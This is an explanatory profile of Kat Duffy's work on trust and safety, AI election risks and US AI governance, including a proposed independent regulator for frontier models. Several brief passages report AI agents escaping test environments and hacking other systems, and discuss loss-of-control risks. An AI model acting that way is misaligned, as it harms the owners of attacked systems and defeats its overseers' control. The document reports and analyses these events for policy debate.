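# Kat Duffy on AI and digital policy

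## Who is Kat Duffy, and what did she learn from governing online platforms?

Kat Duffy is a lawyer by training who works on technology policy at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US membership organisation, think tank and publisher. She is its senior fellow for digital and cyberspace policy and directs LEAD AI, a CFR program that studies how governments and companies deploy AI and how this affects democracy and security. She held both posts in October 2026, when CFR published her answers to school students' questions as *Your Students Asked About AI. A CFR Expert Answered*. Before focusing on AI, she spent about two decades working on internet users' rights and the companies that own online platforms.

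Duffy began her international career in Colombia as a junior professional officer with the UN refugee agency, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' biography, *Kat Duffy*. She then joined the US State Department bureau that funds democracy and human rights work abroad, and later worked at two nonprofits. Atlas Corps' profile, *Kat Duffy*, reports that she guided the development of software to make politics more transparent at the Sunlight Foundation, and ran the technology side of work in more than fifty countries at Internews, which supports independent media. Across her government and nonprofit jobs, she oversaw more than $100 million in aid and philanthropic money, and her projects included early partnerships between activists in danger and private cybersecurity firms. She also founded a consultancy, RightsDuff Strategies, which has advised companies, governments and campaigning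 groups.

Duffy spent five years on the board of the Global Network Initiative, which helps technology companies protect free expression and privacy when governments press them to hand over user data, delete posts or cut off communications. She helped bring in more nongovernmental organisations, and a wider range of them, according to the Atlantic Council's profile, *Kat Duffy*. In February 2024, on *The President's Inbox*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, she recalled that the initiative had examined confidential reports from the largest companies on how they dealt with such demands. She said real coercion means governments raiding a company's local offices, arresting its employees and seizing its servers.

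She drew on that experience when critics accused US federal agencies of pressuring social media companies to remove posts about Covid and elections. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court considered when government persuasion becomes coercion. Duffy's personal view was that companies so used to dealing with other governments know very well that they are free to refuse US officials. The Court ruled in June 2024 that the challengers had no standing to sue, so it did not settle the question.

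She joined CFR in August 2023 (The Org's directory entry, *Kat Duffy*). Fellows work in CFR's Studies Program, and because CFR takes no institutional positions, their opinions are their own. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' announcement of her hiring, *CFR Welcomes Kat Duffy as a Senior Fellow*, her job was to research and write, contribute to the Net Politics blog and oversee updates to CFR's Cyber Operations Tracker. Fellows also chair discussions. In May 2025, Duffy presided over the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Security in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a meeting whose speakers included a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. A good part of the job is bringing together people who disagree, which she had just spent half a year doing elsewhere when she joined.

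### Trust and safety

Trust and safety is the work technology companies do to prevent and handle abuse and harm on their services. Breaking into a social network's servers is a cybersecurity problem, whereas using an ordinary account to harass a journalist is a trust and safety problem. Trust and safety also covers fraud, impersonation, disinformation and images of child sexual abuse.

The Atlantic Council's *Scaling Trust on the Web* (2023), which Duffy's task force produced, breaks the daily work into a loop of detection, enforcement, measurement and disclosure. Once moderators have identified an image of child abuse, software can store a digital fingerprint of it and catch copies by checking every new upload against that fingerprint. An image that nobody has seen before needs a human reviewer or a classifier, which is a program that estimates whether something breaks a rule. Someone then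 has to apply the company's policy, hear any appeal, count the results and publish at least some of them.

More than a hundred thousand people do this work. Most are content moderators, and most moderators work for contractors, in countries such as Ireland, India, the Philippines and Kenya as well as the United States. They run a high risk of post-traumatic stress and depression, and they seldom have influence with the people who write the rules. The task force noted that those rules came overwhelmingly from American values, whatever country the user lived in.

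### The task force and its report

Duffy directed the Task Force for a Trustworthy Future Web, which the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, began assembling in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release and Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Over five months, the task force drew on about forty members, fifteen contributing organisations and dozens of other experts. Its members included Dave Willner, OpenAI's head of trust and safety; Yoel Roth, who had held the equivalent post at Twitter; executives from Discord and Roblox; and digital rights advocates such as Nighat Dad of the Digital Rights Foundation. Mike Masnick, a member who founded the website Techdirt, praised Duffy there in *Important And Needed New Report* for having "wrangled" so many opinionated people.

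The task force's membership calls for some caution. The list has no current employee of Meta, Google or TikTok, although a Google research director contributed from outside. It does include people from ActiveFence and Spectrum Labs, which sell trust and safety services and would gain if companies spent more on them. The Atlantic Council stated that the text did not represent any single member's opinion, so what follows is the task force's view. Duffy spoke for herself only in the director's note at the front, where she credited the group with looking beyond particular problems to the incentives that shape how companies build online spaces.

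The core problem is incentives. Victims and society bear much of the harm that happens on a platform, so the company that runs it spends less on prevention than would be best for everyone. Economists call this a market failure. According to the task force, the shortfall persists because executives see trust and safety as a cost, have no accepted way to tell a good team from a bad one, and get no clear signal of when a growing company should start spending. Venture capitalists also rarely ask new companies for a safety plan. In an annex, the Atlantic Council's *Learning from Cybersecurity, Preparing for Generative AI* (2023), contributors added that firms often wait for a damaging news story and then spend heavily on the problem it described, which may be rare, while more common abuse continues.

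Task force members had mixed views on whether regulation would solve this. The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on how platforms manage risk and what they must disclose, was already pushing companies to act. But members feared that firms would treat the legal minimum as the most they needed to do, and that complying with European rules would draw staff and money away from users elsewhere, especially those who do not speak English. The task force also observed that no technology had ended racism or the struggle for power, and that a democracy must accept some harms that come with its freedoms.

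Its case for civil society (activists, researchers and charities outside government and business) is based on the same economics. A company that earns its money in English-speaking markets has little reason to build good classifiers for other languages, and local groups often notice the damage first. Companies had no standard way of connecting these groups with their product teams, and rarely told the groups what happened to their advice. Since 2015, governments had also proposed about a hundred laws to restrict how such groups register, operate or raise money.

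The recommendations fall under five headings, but the specific ones are more informative. The task force wanted:

- a nonprofit that would build free safety tools for small platforms;
- a common scale for rating the severity of harms, modelled on one that cybersecurity experts use for software flaws;
- a guide for start-ups on what to put in place at each stage of growth;
- centres where companies could warn each other of threats, perhaps beginning with elections;
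- long-term funding for civil society groups, particularly outside the United States and Europe.

Most of this was addressed to philanthropies, and Schmidt Futures and the Hewlett Foundation, both philanthropies themselves, had paid for the project. The remedy seems modest for so large a problem. The task force believed that industry was unable or unwilling to fix it and that governments were too slow. Foundations can pay for tools and training, but they cannot make a reluctant company use them.

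The Atlantic Council report describes both risks and benefits of generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request. The technology reduces the money, time and skill that propagandists and fraudsters need, and it threatens to overwhelm moderators with convincing fakes. The task force thought people had learned some suspicion of online text but not yet of video. Contributors to the annex expected AI to spare moderators the worst material and to help with neglected languages. A model could write and label sample posts in a language, then train a classifier on them, in hours rather than weeks or months. The contributors still wanted people to audit the results, since language models tend to flatter the user and have no internal check on truth. In hindsight, the report's gap is that it hardly mentions AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction.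 The task force pictured AI as something that makes or sorts content.

Companies laid off many trust and safety staff in 2022 and 2023. A more recent account, *The State of Online Safety in Social Media*, appeared in the newsletter of Katie Harbath, who contributed to the task force and has written with Duffy. It reports that more companies now accept the business case for safety, because users who face less harassment participate more. The task force had wanted someone to measure this link between safety and revenue, though a correlation of this kind cannot show which causes which. The account also describes companies automating sensitive areas to save money, even though automation is less reliable there, and reports that failures still harm the Global South most. Government support has also shrunk. Tech Policy Press' *The US Just Logged Off from Internet Freedom* declares that the era of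 American advocacy for digital rights is over. The State Department bureau where Duffy once worked had been central to that advocacy.

### Carrying the lessons over to AI

Duffy compared AI with online platforms most plainly on a 2024 Council on Foreign Relations podcast. The host asked why government should not just leave AI to the market. She answered that there were "lessons that we can take from platforms", and began with the fact that a company's job is to make money. She said government should therefore look for the places where the market is almost certain to fail, and fill those gaps. Her examples included languages that are scarce online and groups about whom little data exists. She was applying the task force's argument about market failure to AI.

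Duffy also said that because private investors had paid for most of the recent progress in AI, the rules governing it in the United States were chiefly those of corporate governance. Those rules were designed to manage risk to investors rather than to society, she said, and may even make risk to society harder to manage. She criticized legislators too. Senators had just berated technology executives for profiting from people's data, but Congress had failed for decades to pass a federal privacy law.

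Duffy also says the United States did too little to extend internet access to poorer countries, while China supplied much of Africa with affordable Huawei equipment. For AI, she wants American officials to listen to what leaders in the "global majority" (her term for the countries where most of the world's people live) need, and to help their engineers join the bodies that write technical standards. She also wants officials to keep talking to companies. American diplomats used to be able to warn a platform that violence was rising in a country it was neglecting, such as Cameroon, and she argues that government will need the same kind of contact to understand AI at all.

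Duffy rejects the idea that guardrails slow innovation, arguing that limits can focus investment and make it less wasteful. That is plausible, but she offered no evidence, and earlier in the same conversation she acknowledged that many people see Europe's rules as a barrier.

The case for building safety in early comes more from the task force than from Duffy personally. Cybersecurity experts slowly learned that they could not add security to a finished product. In the Atlantic Council annex, contributors wanted the trust and safety field to start from that lesson, so that teams find risks before release. They named generative AI as a field where the race to be first to market works against this.

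Others have since made similar comparisons. Napoli and Adi (2025), in *On moving fast and breaking things.. again*, examined the missteps of social media governance for lessons about generative AI. Members of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, did something similar in Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn from Social Media's Tribulations*.

A serious objection to all of them is that learning from mistakes is a poor plan if the first big one cannot be undone. On a platform, the danger comes from people, and the company can remove a post, close an account or rewrite a rule. Trust and safety teams learned by seeing what went wrong and adjusting. The results could be terrible, as in Myanmar, where Meta admitted that people had used its service to incite violence against the Rohingya, but Meta never lost control of the service. Some people fear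 that humans will lose control of advanced AI. Chris McGuire, a colleague of Duffy's, refers in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* to warnings from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that this could happen soon. Even a former member of TikTok's safety staff who finds close parallels between the two fields concedes, in Tech Policy Press' *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, that the stakes are now higher and there is less time to correct course.

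The task force had already conceded part of this in the Atlantic Council report, where it wrote that old remedies might not suit new technologies, or even be feasible with them, and that entirely new risks might appear. Its members also did not agree that trust and safety was an adequate frame by itself. These concessions do not answer the objection. Designing for safety before release is a better answer, but only for dangers that designers can foresee and test for.

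Duffy's own version of the comparison is stronger than the general one because it is about incentives and does not depend on moderation tools working on AI. A company that underspends on preventing harassment because the harm falls on other people has the same reason to underspend on keeping a powerful model under control. Losing control of its own model would hurt the company too, perhaps fatally, so it has more reason to be careful than a platform ever had. But the company's losses are limited to what it owns, and the rest of the damage would fall on people who had no say in the risk.

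## Which dangers of AI worry her most?

Duffy is concerned that a small group of people and companies is gathering economic, political and technological power and will use it with little regard for the public's interest. She also worries that crime rings, armed militias and malicious hackers can use AI to work faster and on a larger scale, and that it has become hard to tell fact from fiction. Losing control of a powerful model is not among the dangers she puts first. Answering students' questions in October 2026, she said she did not fear that AI would end humanity. She joked that if humanity does get wiped out, the record will probably show that "we did it to ourselves", unless it was an asteroid.

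As a mother of school-age children, she also worries about AI in schools, though she says this worry is not really about AI. She thinks American schools have shown that they cannot use technology well, and that children now spend more time roaming the internet than their own neighbourhoods. She believes that adding AI to a broken system only breaks it faster. She would first ask whether parents and teachers are satisfied with what children learn and how they learn it.

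She is surely right that software will not fix a school that teaches badly. But she gave no evidence for such a sweeping judgment of the schools, and even good schools have to decide what to do about homework that a chatbot can write.

Duffy sees most dangers of AI as existing weaknesses that AI makes worse. This reasoning fits crime well, since trafficking and fraud existed before AI and AI now helps with both. In CFR's *AI Is Supercharging Cyber Scams and Human Trafficking in Southeast Asia*, Rita Fernández, a fellow stationed at the UN migration agency, describes how criminal networks use AI both to lure people into scam centres and to deceive the victims of the fraud. Duffy's fear about concentrated power is harder to test, because she did not say how she would measure it or what abuse she expects. The 2024 elections provided a test of her fear about fact and fiction.

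### What she expected in 2024

Countries were due to hold more than eighty elections that year, the first big round since ChatGPT's release. Duffy and Katie Harbath, Meta's top election policy official until 2021, wrote "Defending the Year of Democracy" in *Foreign Affairs* about what it would take to protect those elections from hostile actors. The essay covers AI, cybersecurity and internet governance together, according to CFR's *The President's Inbox Recap*. Duffy explained her thinking about AI at length on the CFR podcast *The Year of AI and Elections* (2023), alongside Yoel Roth, a former Twitter executive who had served on her task force.

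Duffy argued that generative AI was making it easier and cheaper to fake audio and video, and in many languages at once. Text had always been easy to alter and photos fairly easy, but fake audio had taken skill, and fake video had taken training and money. She expected the tools to sell soon for "like $1.99 in an app store", so that middle schoolers could make the kind of disinformation that once required a state. Many people would have a reason to use them. Foreign governments wanted influence, but a content farm in Southeast Asia might fake a scandalous tape just to earn money from the clicks, without caring who won.

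How far a fake spread would depend on the platform. Someone who gets the news from Telegram or a private WhatsApp group sees different material, under different rules, from someone on Instagram. In February 2024, on CFR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence, With Kat Duffy*, Duffy also said that a company determined to remove footage of a shooting can clear it from its own service within minutes or hours, but anyone who has recorded it can post it elsewhere. The people who might catch a fake were also in a worse position than in earlier elections, because partisan critics were attacking disinformation researchers and trust and safety layoffs had hit election teams especially hard.

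She cared most about how all this would affect trust. On the 2023 CFR podcast, she said bad information had done the most damage in past elections by making people doubt the electoral process itself. Cheap fakes would make that easier and increase the "liar's dividend", a term from the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron for the benefit liars get once everyone knows recordings can be fake, because they can then deny real ones. Roth's example was the 2016 *Access Hollywood* tape, in which Donald Trump boasted about groping women. Roth suggested that people could dismiss it as a fabrication if it came out now.

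Duffy did not claim to know how the year would go, and she saw some benefits. AI might let fact-checkers correct candidates almost instantly during a live debate. She thought her middle schooler's friends were already healthily sceptical, and if people grew tired enough of fakes, they might again want carefully checked news.

### What she asked for

Duffy set out what she wanted from companies in an article about Indonesia, published just before the country voted on February 14, 2024. Prabowo Subianto, a defence minister whom critics accuse of human rights abuses, was running for president and presenting himself as a cuddly grandfather. His campaign had used the image generator Midjourney to make a cartoon avatar of him, although Midjourney's terms prohibited images for political campaigns. OpenAI had announced a similar ban, but an Indonesian consultant told Reuters that he had built an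 app on OpenAI's models and sold the service to 700 legislative candidates. The app could write speeches and slogans, but he said it supported candidates' decisions, not political campaigns.

Duffy (2024), in *AI in Context*, concluded that no company could yet stop people from using its AI tools against its rules, and that no platform had ever enforced its policies equally around the world. She still thought voluntary commitments were worth having, provided that outsiders could check them. For that she wanted support for independent research and reporting, and for local journalists, content moderators, campaigners and electoral authorities. She did not say who should pay. (Her task force had looked mainly to foundations.)

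Duffy wanted the US government to be in contact with platforms, but that contact had almost stopped. In the *Murthy* case, a lower court had barred many federal agencies from discussing a range of topics with social media companies. The Supreme Court suspended that order while it considered the case, but Duffy said on the February 2024 CFR podcast that agencies were mostly behaving as if the order still applied. Congressional subpoenas had frightened officials too. She said the United States might be "the only government in the world that thinks it can't go to" the companies about such things.

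She was less sure what the law should do about the fakes themselves. An explicit fake image of a woman running for office and an obvious parody are technically the same thing, and she left open how far free speech should protect each. That is fair, but it means she asked for better monitoring without saying what should happen to much of what the monitors found.

### What the elections showed

The wave of effective fakes did not come. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined cases from *Wired* magazine's list of AI uses in elections worldwide. For each case, they identified the AI's purpose and estimated the cost of making something similar without it. Half involved no intent to deceive, and the deceptive ones would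 have been cheap to make without AI.

That second finding is a problem for Duffy's argument, which started from the falling cost of producing convincing lies. If they were already cheap to produce, making them cheaper matters less than whether people want to believe them.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, counted 16 viral AI fakes during the British general election and 11 during the European Parliament and French elections combined. Its report, *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), found no evidence that they had meaningfully changed the results. An essay in Diálogo Político (2025) likewise found that AI content was largely absent from most 2024 elections and that relatively few people saw it.

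People did use AI in elections. *AI-pocalypse Now?* (Carr and Köhler, 2024) describes a fake Joe Biden urging Americans not to vote, and deepfake videos in Taiwan that Microsoft linked to China. Microsoft called the videos the first case it had confirmed of a state using AI-generated material to influence a foreign election. Both the fake Biden and the Taiwan videos were quickly exposed. Campaigns in Pakistan, Indonesia and India used AI more heavily, partly for candidates' own messages.

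These counts are limited because researchers can count viral posts on public platforms much more easily than fakes in private chats, which is where Duffy thought some voters were living in a different reality. No one can say how much the precautions helped, either. Twenty-seven companies signed a one-year accord against deceptive election content, Google restricted what its Gemini chatbot would say about elections, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT would refer voters' questions to outside sources ahead of certain elections, according to CDT (2025), a US digital rights group. The results also reflect the tools available in 2024. Duffy said that October that fake video still lagged behind fake text, audio and photos, so the results are weak evidence about what newer models could do.

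AI's largest effect may have come from Prabowo's avatar, which a count of deceptions also leaves out because everyone could see that it was a cartoon. A first-time voter told a reporter that she would vote for him mainly because he was *gemoy*, slang for cute, according to The Star's *Generative AI faces major test in election* (2024). Prabowo won, though he was already the leading candidate, and one voter proves little. Still, an image can help change how voters see a politician without fooling anybody about how his campaign made it. To her credit, Duffy noticed this case before the vote.

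The most harmful rumour of the US campaign, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets, did not depend on AI. Elaine Kamarck of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, traced its spread at an online event that Brookings held with CFR (2024). The false story began in local Facebook groups, passed through a neo-Nazi group and some large accounts on X, and reached Trump, who repeated it in a presidential debate. One widely shared photo showed the real arrest, in a different city, of a woman who was not Haitian. Springfield received thirty-three bomb threats.

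The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2024) predicted in February that the main technological threat would be the distribution of false and hateful content on social media rather than its creation with AI. The Springfield case fits that prediction better than it fits Duffy's point about cheap fakes, though she also stressed distribution.

By contrast, Issue One (2024), a US group that campaigns for political reform, wrote that fears of a "post-truth election" had in many ways come true. It cited Russia, China and Iran amplifying false stories about noncitizens voting and ballot drop boxes. This is serious, but it shows foreign governments exploiting American divisions, which they were already doing before generative AI.

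### Was she right about trust?

By October 2024, Duffy had changed her emphasis. She told the CFR audience that the greatest threats were "sociological" rather than technological, and that there was no evidence the coming election would be less secure than earlier ones. Her main example was Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina. When reporters linked him to years of offensive posts on several websites, he blamed an AI-generated conspiracy. Duffy found this implausible because someone would have had to plant posts under the same username over many years. But his denial shifted the discussion from what the posts implied about him to whether he had written them.

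Trump did something similar in August 2024, when he falsely claimed that Kamala Harris had "A.I.'d" the crowd at one of her rallies (Jackson and Conroy, 2024, *Apocalypse later?*).

Duffy was right to expect people to try to exploit the liar's dividend, but it is unclear whether this helps them. Robinson lost heavily. Trump won, but it would be hard to credit his win to a remark about a crowd photo.

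The polling she cited also supports her argument less than it first appears. Only 37 percent of Americans said they would trust the result a lot whoever won. But 60 percent of Harris supporters said they would trust it a lot if Harris lost, against 21 percent of Trump supporters if Trump lost. Both groups faced the same deepfakes, so the gap probably has more to do with Trump's years of claiming that the 2020 election was stolen.

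Warning people also carries a risk. *Don't Panic Yet*, a later review from the Knight First Amendment Institute, says that alarm about AI could reduce people's trust in democracy, distract from other harms and lead to poor policy, among other effects. If distrust is the main danger, experts who spend a year describing how AI might wreck elections may add to it. Duffy seems to have seen this problem, since she firmly told her audience in October that the election was secure. But the 2023 podcast must have left many listeners more worried.

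The events of 2024 have not ended the concern. George and Klaus (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, still see substantial threats to democracy from AI, as well as opportunities to improve representation and citizen participation. Duffy's broad worry about fact and fiction remains reasonable, but her explanation of how cheap fakes would produce distrust is less well supported.

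### Extinction and loss of control

Duffy gave no argument for her answer on extinction, and other people were then taking a related danger, loss of control of AI, very seriously. A week earlier, her colleague Chris McGuire, who led work on US-China AI policy in the Biden White House, had cited the AI companies' warnings about it in a Council on Foreign Relations article. He also wrote that the two countries would eventually need to negotiate an agreement to ensure that neither fields a model that endangers the public. Over the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems, and Reuters was still covering those incidents in December 2026.

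Such warnings can be suspect, because a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it. On the 2023 CFR podcast, Roth complained about people in Silicon Valley whose alarm over the distant future mainly served their own companies, and Duffy agreed with him that people should focus on immediate risks. By 2026, though, the risk was no longer so distant. Self-promotion also explains the disclosures less well than the warnings, because admitting that an agent broke out and attacked someone else's system invites investigation.

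The student asked Duffy only about human extinction, and an agent that escapes a test is still a very long way from that. A person could think that serious losses of control are likely but extinction is not, so her "no" is compatible with a good deal of concern about control. But she went on to say that she worries much more about how quickly "humans will use AI in ways that impact other humans", which leaves out the possibility that an AI system does something nobody wanted. Her joke does not settle whether she worries about losing control, since people who built a machine they could not control would also have done it to themselves.

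Duffy may have left out AI systems that pursue their own aims because she tends to look for existing weaknesses. That approach works when AI helps a fraudster or burdens a struggling school, since both were already there, but a system with its own aims would be a new actor. She also did not discuss the worst kinds of misuse, such as a small group using AI to make a biological weapon, where greater speed and scale could lead to a catastrophe and not just more crime.

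Her answer was a short one for schools, and it makes some sense to direct worried students towards problems they can do something about. But her fear of concentrated power leads back to the subject she passed over. On the day her answers appeared, Connor Martin, another fellow, argued in CFR's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that a new White House accord recommended independent evaluators and oversight by company boards without compelling anyone to adopt them. He wrote that such a pledge will not slow companies down as long as they gain more from racing ahead than they lose from a safety failure. So the few companies whose power troubles Duffy also decide how much risk of losing control is acceptable.

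## How does she think the United States should govern AI and compete with China?

Duffy wants public institutions to make some of the decisions about AI that companies now make alone. She thinks the federal government should pay for research that the market neglects, and that independent institutions should test the most powerful models. She looks to state governments for rules on how schools, insurers and the police use AI. She thinks the United States mostly holds itself back in the competition with China, and she wants it to build AI that other countries have good reason to trust.

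### Could Washington lead under Biden?

On the February 2024 CFR podcast, the host asked Duffy whether the United States could lead on global AI rules or whether Europe and China would write them. She said China was regulating its models closely and the European Union had just agreed on its AI Act, which sets duties according to how risky a use or model is. The United States was in "limbo", as President Biden had signed an executive order on AI but Congress had passed no general law.

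She still thought the United States could play an important part in governing AI, because she sees governance as creating incentives as well as setting limits. The country attracts scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs who want to build things, and she counted that as a form of influence over AI. On this view, a research budget is also a tool of governance.

Her main legal worry was a Supreme Court case about the Chevron doctrine, under which courts accepted a federal agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. Congress can't foresee every situation, so any AI law would leave agencies a lot to interpret. Duffy said that if judges took over that job, lower courts would disagree and businesses would not know what the law required. The Court overturned the doctrine that June. There is still no general AI law for judges to interpret, so her prediction remains untested for AI, but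 the ruling means Congress will have to spell out any powers it wants an AI regulator to have.

Trump overturned Biden's order (AIhub, *Top AI ethics and policy issues of 2025*, 2026). A president can undo a predecessor's order with a signature, so her complaint that Congress had not acted was serious.

### Paying for the science behind AI

In May 2025, the White House wanted to protect federal AI research while deeply cutting the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research at American universities. Duffy and Elbaum (2025), in *Trump's 'Big, Beautiful' Blunder on AI*, argued that the cuts would damage AI itself. Sebastian Elbaum is a computer scientist who was then CFR's technologist in residence.

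AI depends on work that is not labeled as AI in budgets, such as data management, cybersecurity, networking and software engineering. It also needs chemists, biologists and engineers who know which problems are worth solving. Duffy and Elbaum wrote that university researchers had worked on deep neural networks, the basis of today's models, for decades while many people dismissed the idea. Companies look for returns much sooner, and the next breakthrough could come from a laboratory that is about to lose its funding.

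Their example of money well spent was the National AI Research Resource, a federal program that shares computing power with researchers. They wrote that a supercomputing centre it supports gives thousands of researchers at 200 universities access to powerful machines, data and software for $10 million a year. Meta had spent an estimated $170 million to train one model, and Google had spent $191 million on Gemini Ultra. Either sum would fund the centre for at least seventeen years.

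The figures show how little the public program costs, but they cannot support the comparison of efficiency that Duffy and Elbaum drew from them, because the two sums buy very different things. One pays for a finished commercial model and the other for time on shared computers, and the article does not measure what researchers achieved with that time. Its point about dependence is stronger. A bill before Congress, the CREATE AI Act, would have put the program into law but left it relying on voluntary contributions from agencies and companies, which Duffy and Elbaum considered a fatal flaw.

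They also conflated the "Big, Beautiful Bill" that the House had just passed with the president's separate budget request. The cut was in the request, which sought $3.9 billion for the NSF, down from about $9 billion; the bill did not set the agency's annual budget. Congress rejected most of the cut and in January 2026 gave the NSF about $8.75 billion for the year, but Duffy and Elbaum had wanted the country to invest more in science. The total also does not reflect the many existing grants that the agency had cancelled in 2025.

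### A mixed verdict on the AI Action Plan

*The Opportunities and Risks of Trump's AI Action Plan*, by Brandt, Duffy and colleagues, contains seven separate assessments of the strategy that the Trump administration released on July 23, 2025. Duffy liked much of the strategy, including its plans to expand the computing program that she and Elbaum had just defended, evaluate at least some of the risks of frontier models (the most capable ones), and prepare workers for the changes ahead. Another contributor, Michael Horowitz, warned that many of the recommendations might come to nothing because the plan did not specify where the money would come from.

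Duffy supported full-stack export, selling other countries a complete package of chips, cloud services, models and support. She expected controversy, but thought federal incentives would help American companies compete with China's heavily subsidised products.

She criticized the plan's diplomacy, saying it treated even old allies as "mere markets to be captured". The administration wanted more influence in international bodies, but it had just fired many of the State Department's technology experts and decided to leave the World Health Organization and UNESCO, both of which try to shape AI. India and the European Union were trying to become less dependent on foreign technology, whether American or Chinese.

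These two judgments are hard to combine. A complete package appeals to the seller partly because it makes the buyer dependent, and India and the EU were trying to avoid dependence. Duffy saw the resistance but did not say how to design a package that a wary ally would accept.

Jonathan Hillman, who studies geoeconomics at CFR, viewed the export plan more favorably. He observed that Huawei keeps winning business abroad because it offers everything together, including training and finance. He would involve fewer US agencies and concentrate on emerging markets, especially smaller economies where the Chinese offer is sometimes the only one. Focusing on those smaller economies avoids some of the difficulty Duffy sees, since a country with a single supplier becomes less dependent when it gains a second.

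Some people who want much less regulation than Duffy does also want better diplomacy. The National Taxpayers Union's *Developing a Flexible, Innovation-Focused US Approach to AI Governance* recommends closer cooperation with partner countries and a more active American role in bodies such as the OECD. But unlike Duffy, who welcomes action by states, it treats the growth of state regulation as a risk.

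### Designing a regulator

Jessica Brandt raised a problem with the Action Plan that Duffy did not. She asked what happens if an evaluation shows that a model is dangerous, and who decides whether the company's safeguards are good enough.

A year later, Duffy helped to describe an institution that could at least do the evaluating. Her co-authors were Vinh Nguyen, a CFR fellow and former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, formerly chief AI adviser at the federal agency for measurement standards. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) responded to a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms pay for and which oversees them under a federal agency's supervision. AI companies would submit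 their models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. They would do so voluntarily at first, but it would later become a requirement for releasing a model in the United States. Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on the same template.

The three authors thought this form could work, but they worried about companies paying their own evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, firms that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them, and this arrangement made the public lose trust in the ratings. FINRA tries to protect itself by having more public than industry members on its board, but the authors said public members can develop conflicts of interest too.

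They proposed dividing the work. Money from outside the industry would pay for the standards that define "safe" and "tested". AI companies could pay for shared testing tools. Independent institutions would carry out the evaluations, perhaps RAND, a research organisation experienced in classified work, alongside a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. Each company would commit both money and access to its models in one multiyear agreement, so that it could not quietly withdraw either.

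That access would include models that a company has built but not released. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that AI agents had got out of test environments, and a check in the last thirty days before release could come too late for that kind of failure. So the article, which Duffy wrote with two co-authors, deals with some of the danger she passed over when a student asked her about extinction.

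A body with early access to every leading model would also be a prime target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues wanted a small group of intelligence officials to advise on threats but not write the tests. Under their proposal, the public would see ratings, companies would receive confidential findings, and details of dangerous capabilities would stay classified. They wanted these rules in place before the first secret finding because they expect official secrecy to grow when nobody has defined its limits.

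They admitted that nobody yet knows how to test these systems well. Benchmarks stop being informative once models reach the top scores, results come without a stated margin of error, and a model can change after its test. They therefore wanted the body to certify a company's testing and monitoring process instead of one version of a model, and to call its early findings provisional. They also wanted to reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups. This partly addresses the problem with full-stack export, since an ally has more reason to accept a certificate it helped design.

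The proposal is weaker on money and power. It did not name a source for the neutral funding or explain why a company would sign an agreement that opens up its unreleased models if its rivals could refuse. It also left Brandt's question about dangerous models unanswered. It called for a "neutral convener" to help draft the blueprint, a role for which think tanks like the authors' own would be obvious candidates.

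### States and the federal government

In October 2026, Duffy told students that Americans were "clamoring" for some governance of AI and that the federal government, at least for now, "hasn't taken that on". She pointed them towards the states, which are responsible for much of what national governments run elsewhere, including schools, elections, health care and policing. State and local officials will therefore decide a lot about the software on school laptops, insurers' use of AI in decisions about care, and facial recognition by local police. She called this the most exciting opening for young people in politics she had seen in her lifetime.

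This is good advice about the uses she named, but it works less well for training powerful models, where a failure in one state could harm people everywhere. Her July article with Nguyen and Tabassi proposed a national body for such models, which complements this advice, although she did not connect the two for the students.

She also did not warn them about preemption, federal action that overrides state laws or blocks their enforcement. The bill the House passed in May 2025 contained a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, written before the 2026 midterm elections, found that many Republicans and one or two influential Democrats in Congress still wanted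 preemption. A new moratorium would probably have to come with real federal rules, because Republicans would need seven Democratic senators to get past a filibuster. The institute thought the most likely result was no deal.

The federal government had been active on AI, but some of that activity was aimed at stopping states from governing it. A student who spends a year campaigning for a state AI law might see the federal government try to block it.

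Washington had also dealt with the models directly. In May 2026, Trump withdrew an order he was about to sign that would have given trusted federal agencies and defenders of critical infrastructure up to ninety days of early access to frontier models, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. By June 2 he had signed a version that shortened the period to thirty days, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast-Lane* (2026). The companies' participation was voluntary. The government acted much more forcefully in June, when it caused two of the most capable American models to become unavailable worldwide for eighteen days. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, called for an approach between those extremes.

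On September 29, two days before CFR published Duffy's answers, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence. Trump called it "morally binding". Connor Martin, who used to negotiate enforceable security agreements with companies at the Treasury, reviewed the one-page accord for CFR and criticised it. The signers believed that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits, but the companies firmly committed only to meeting regularly to establish standards and best practices. Martin found the accord less detailed than the voluntary commitments Biden obtained in 2023.

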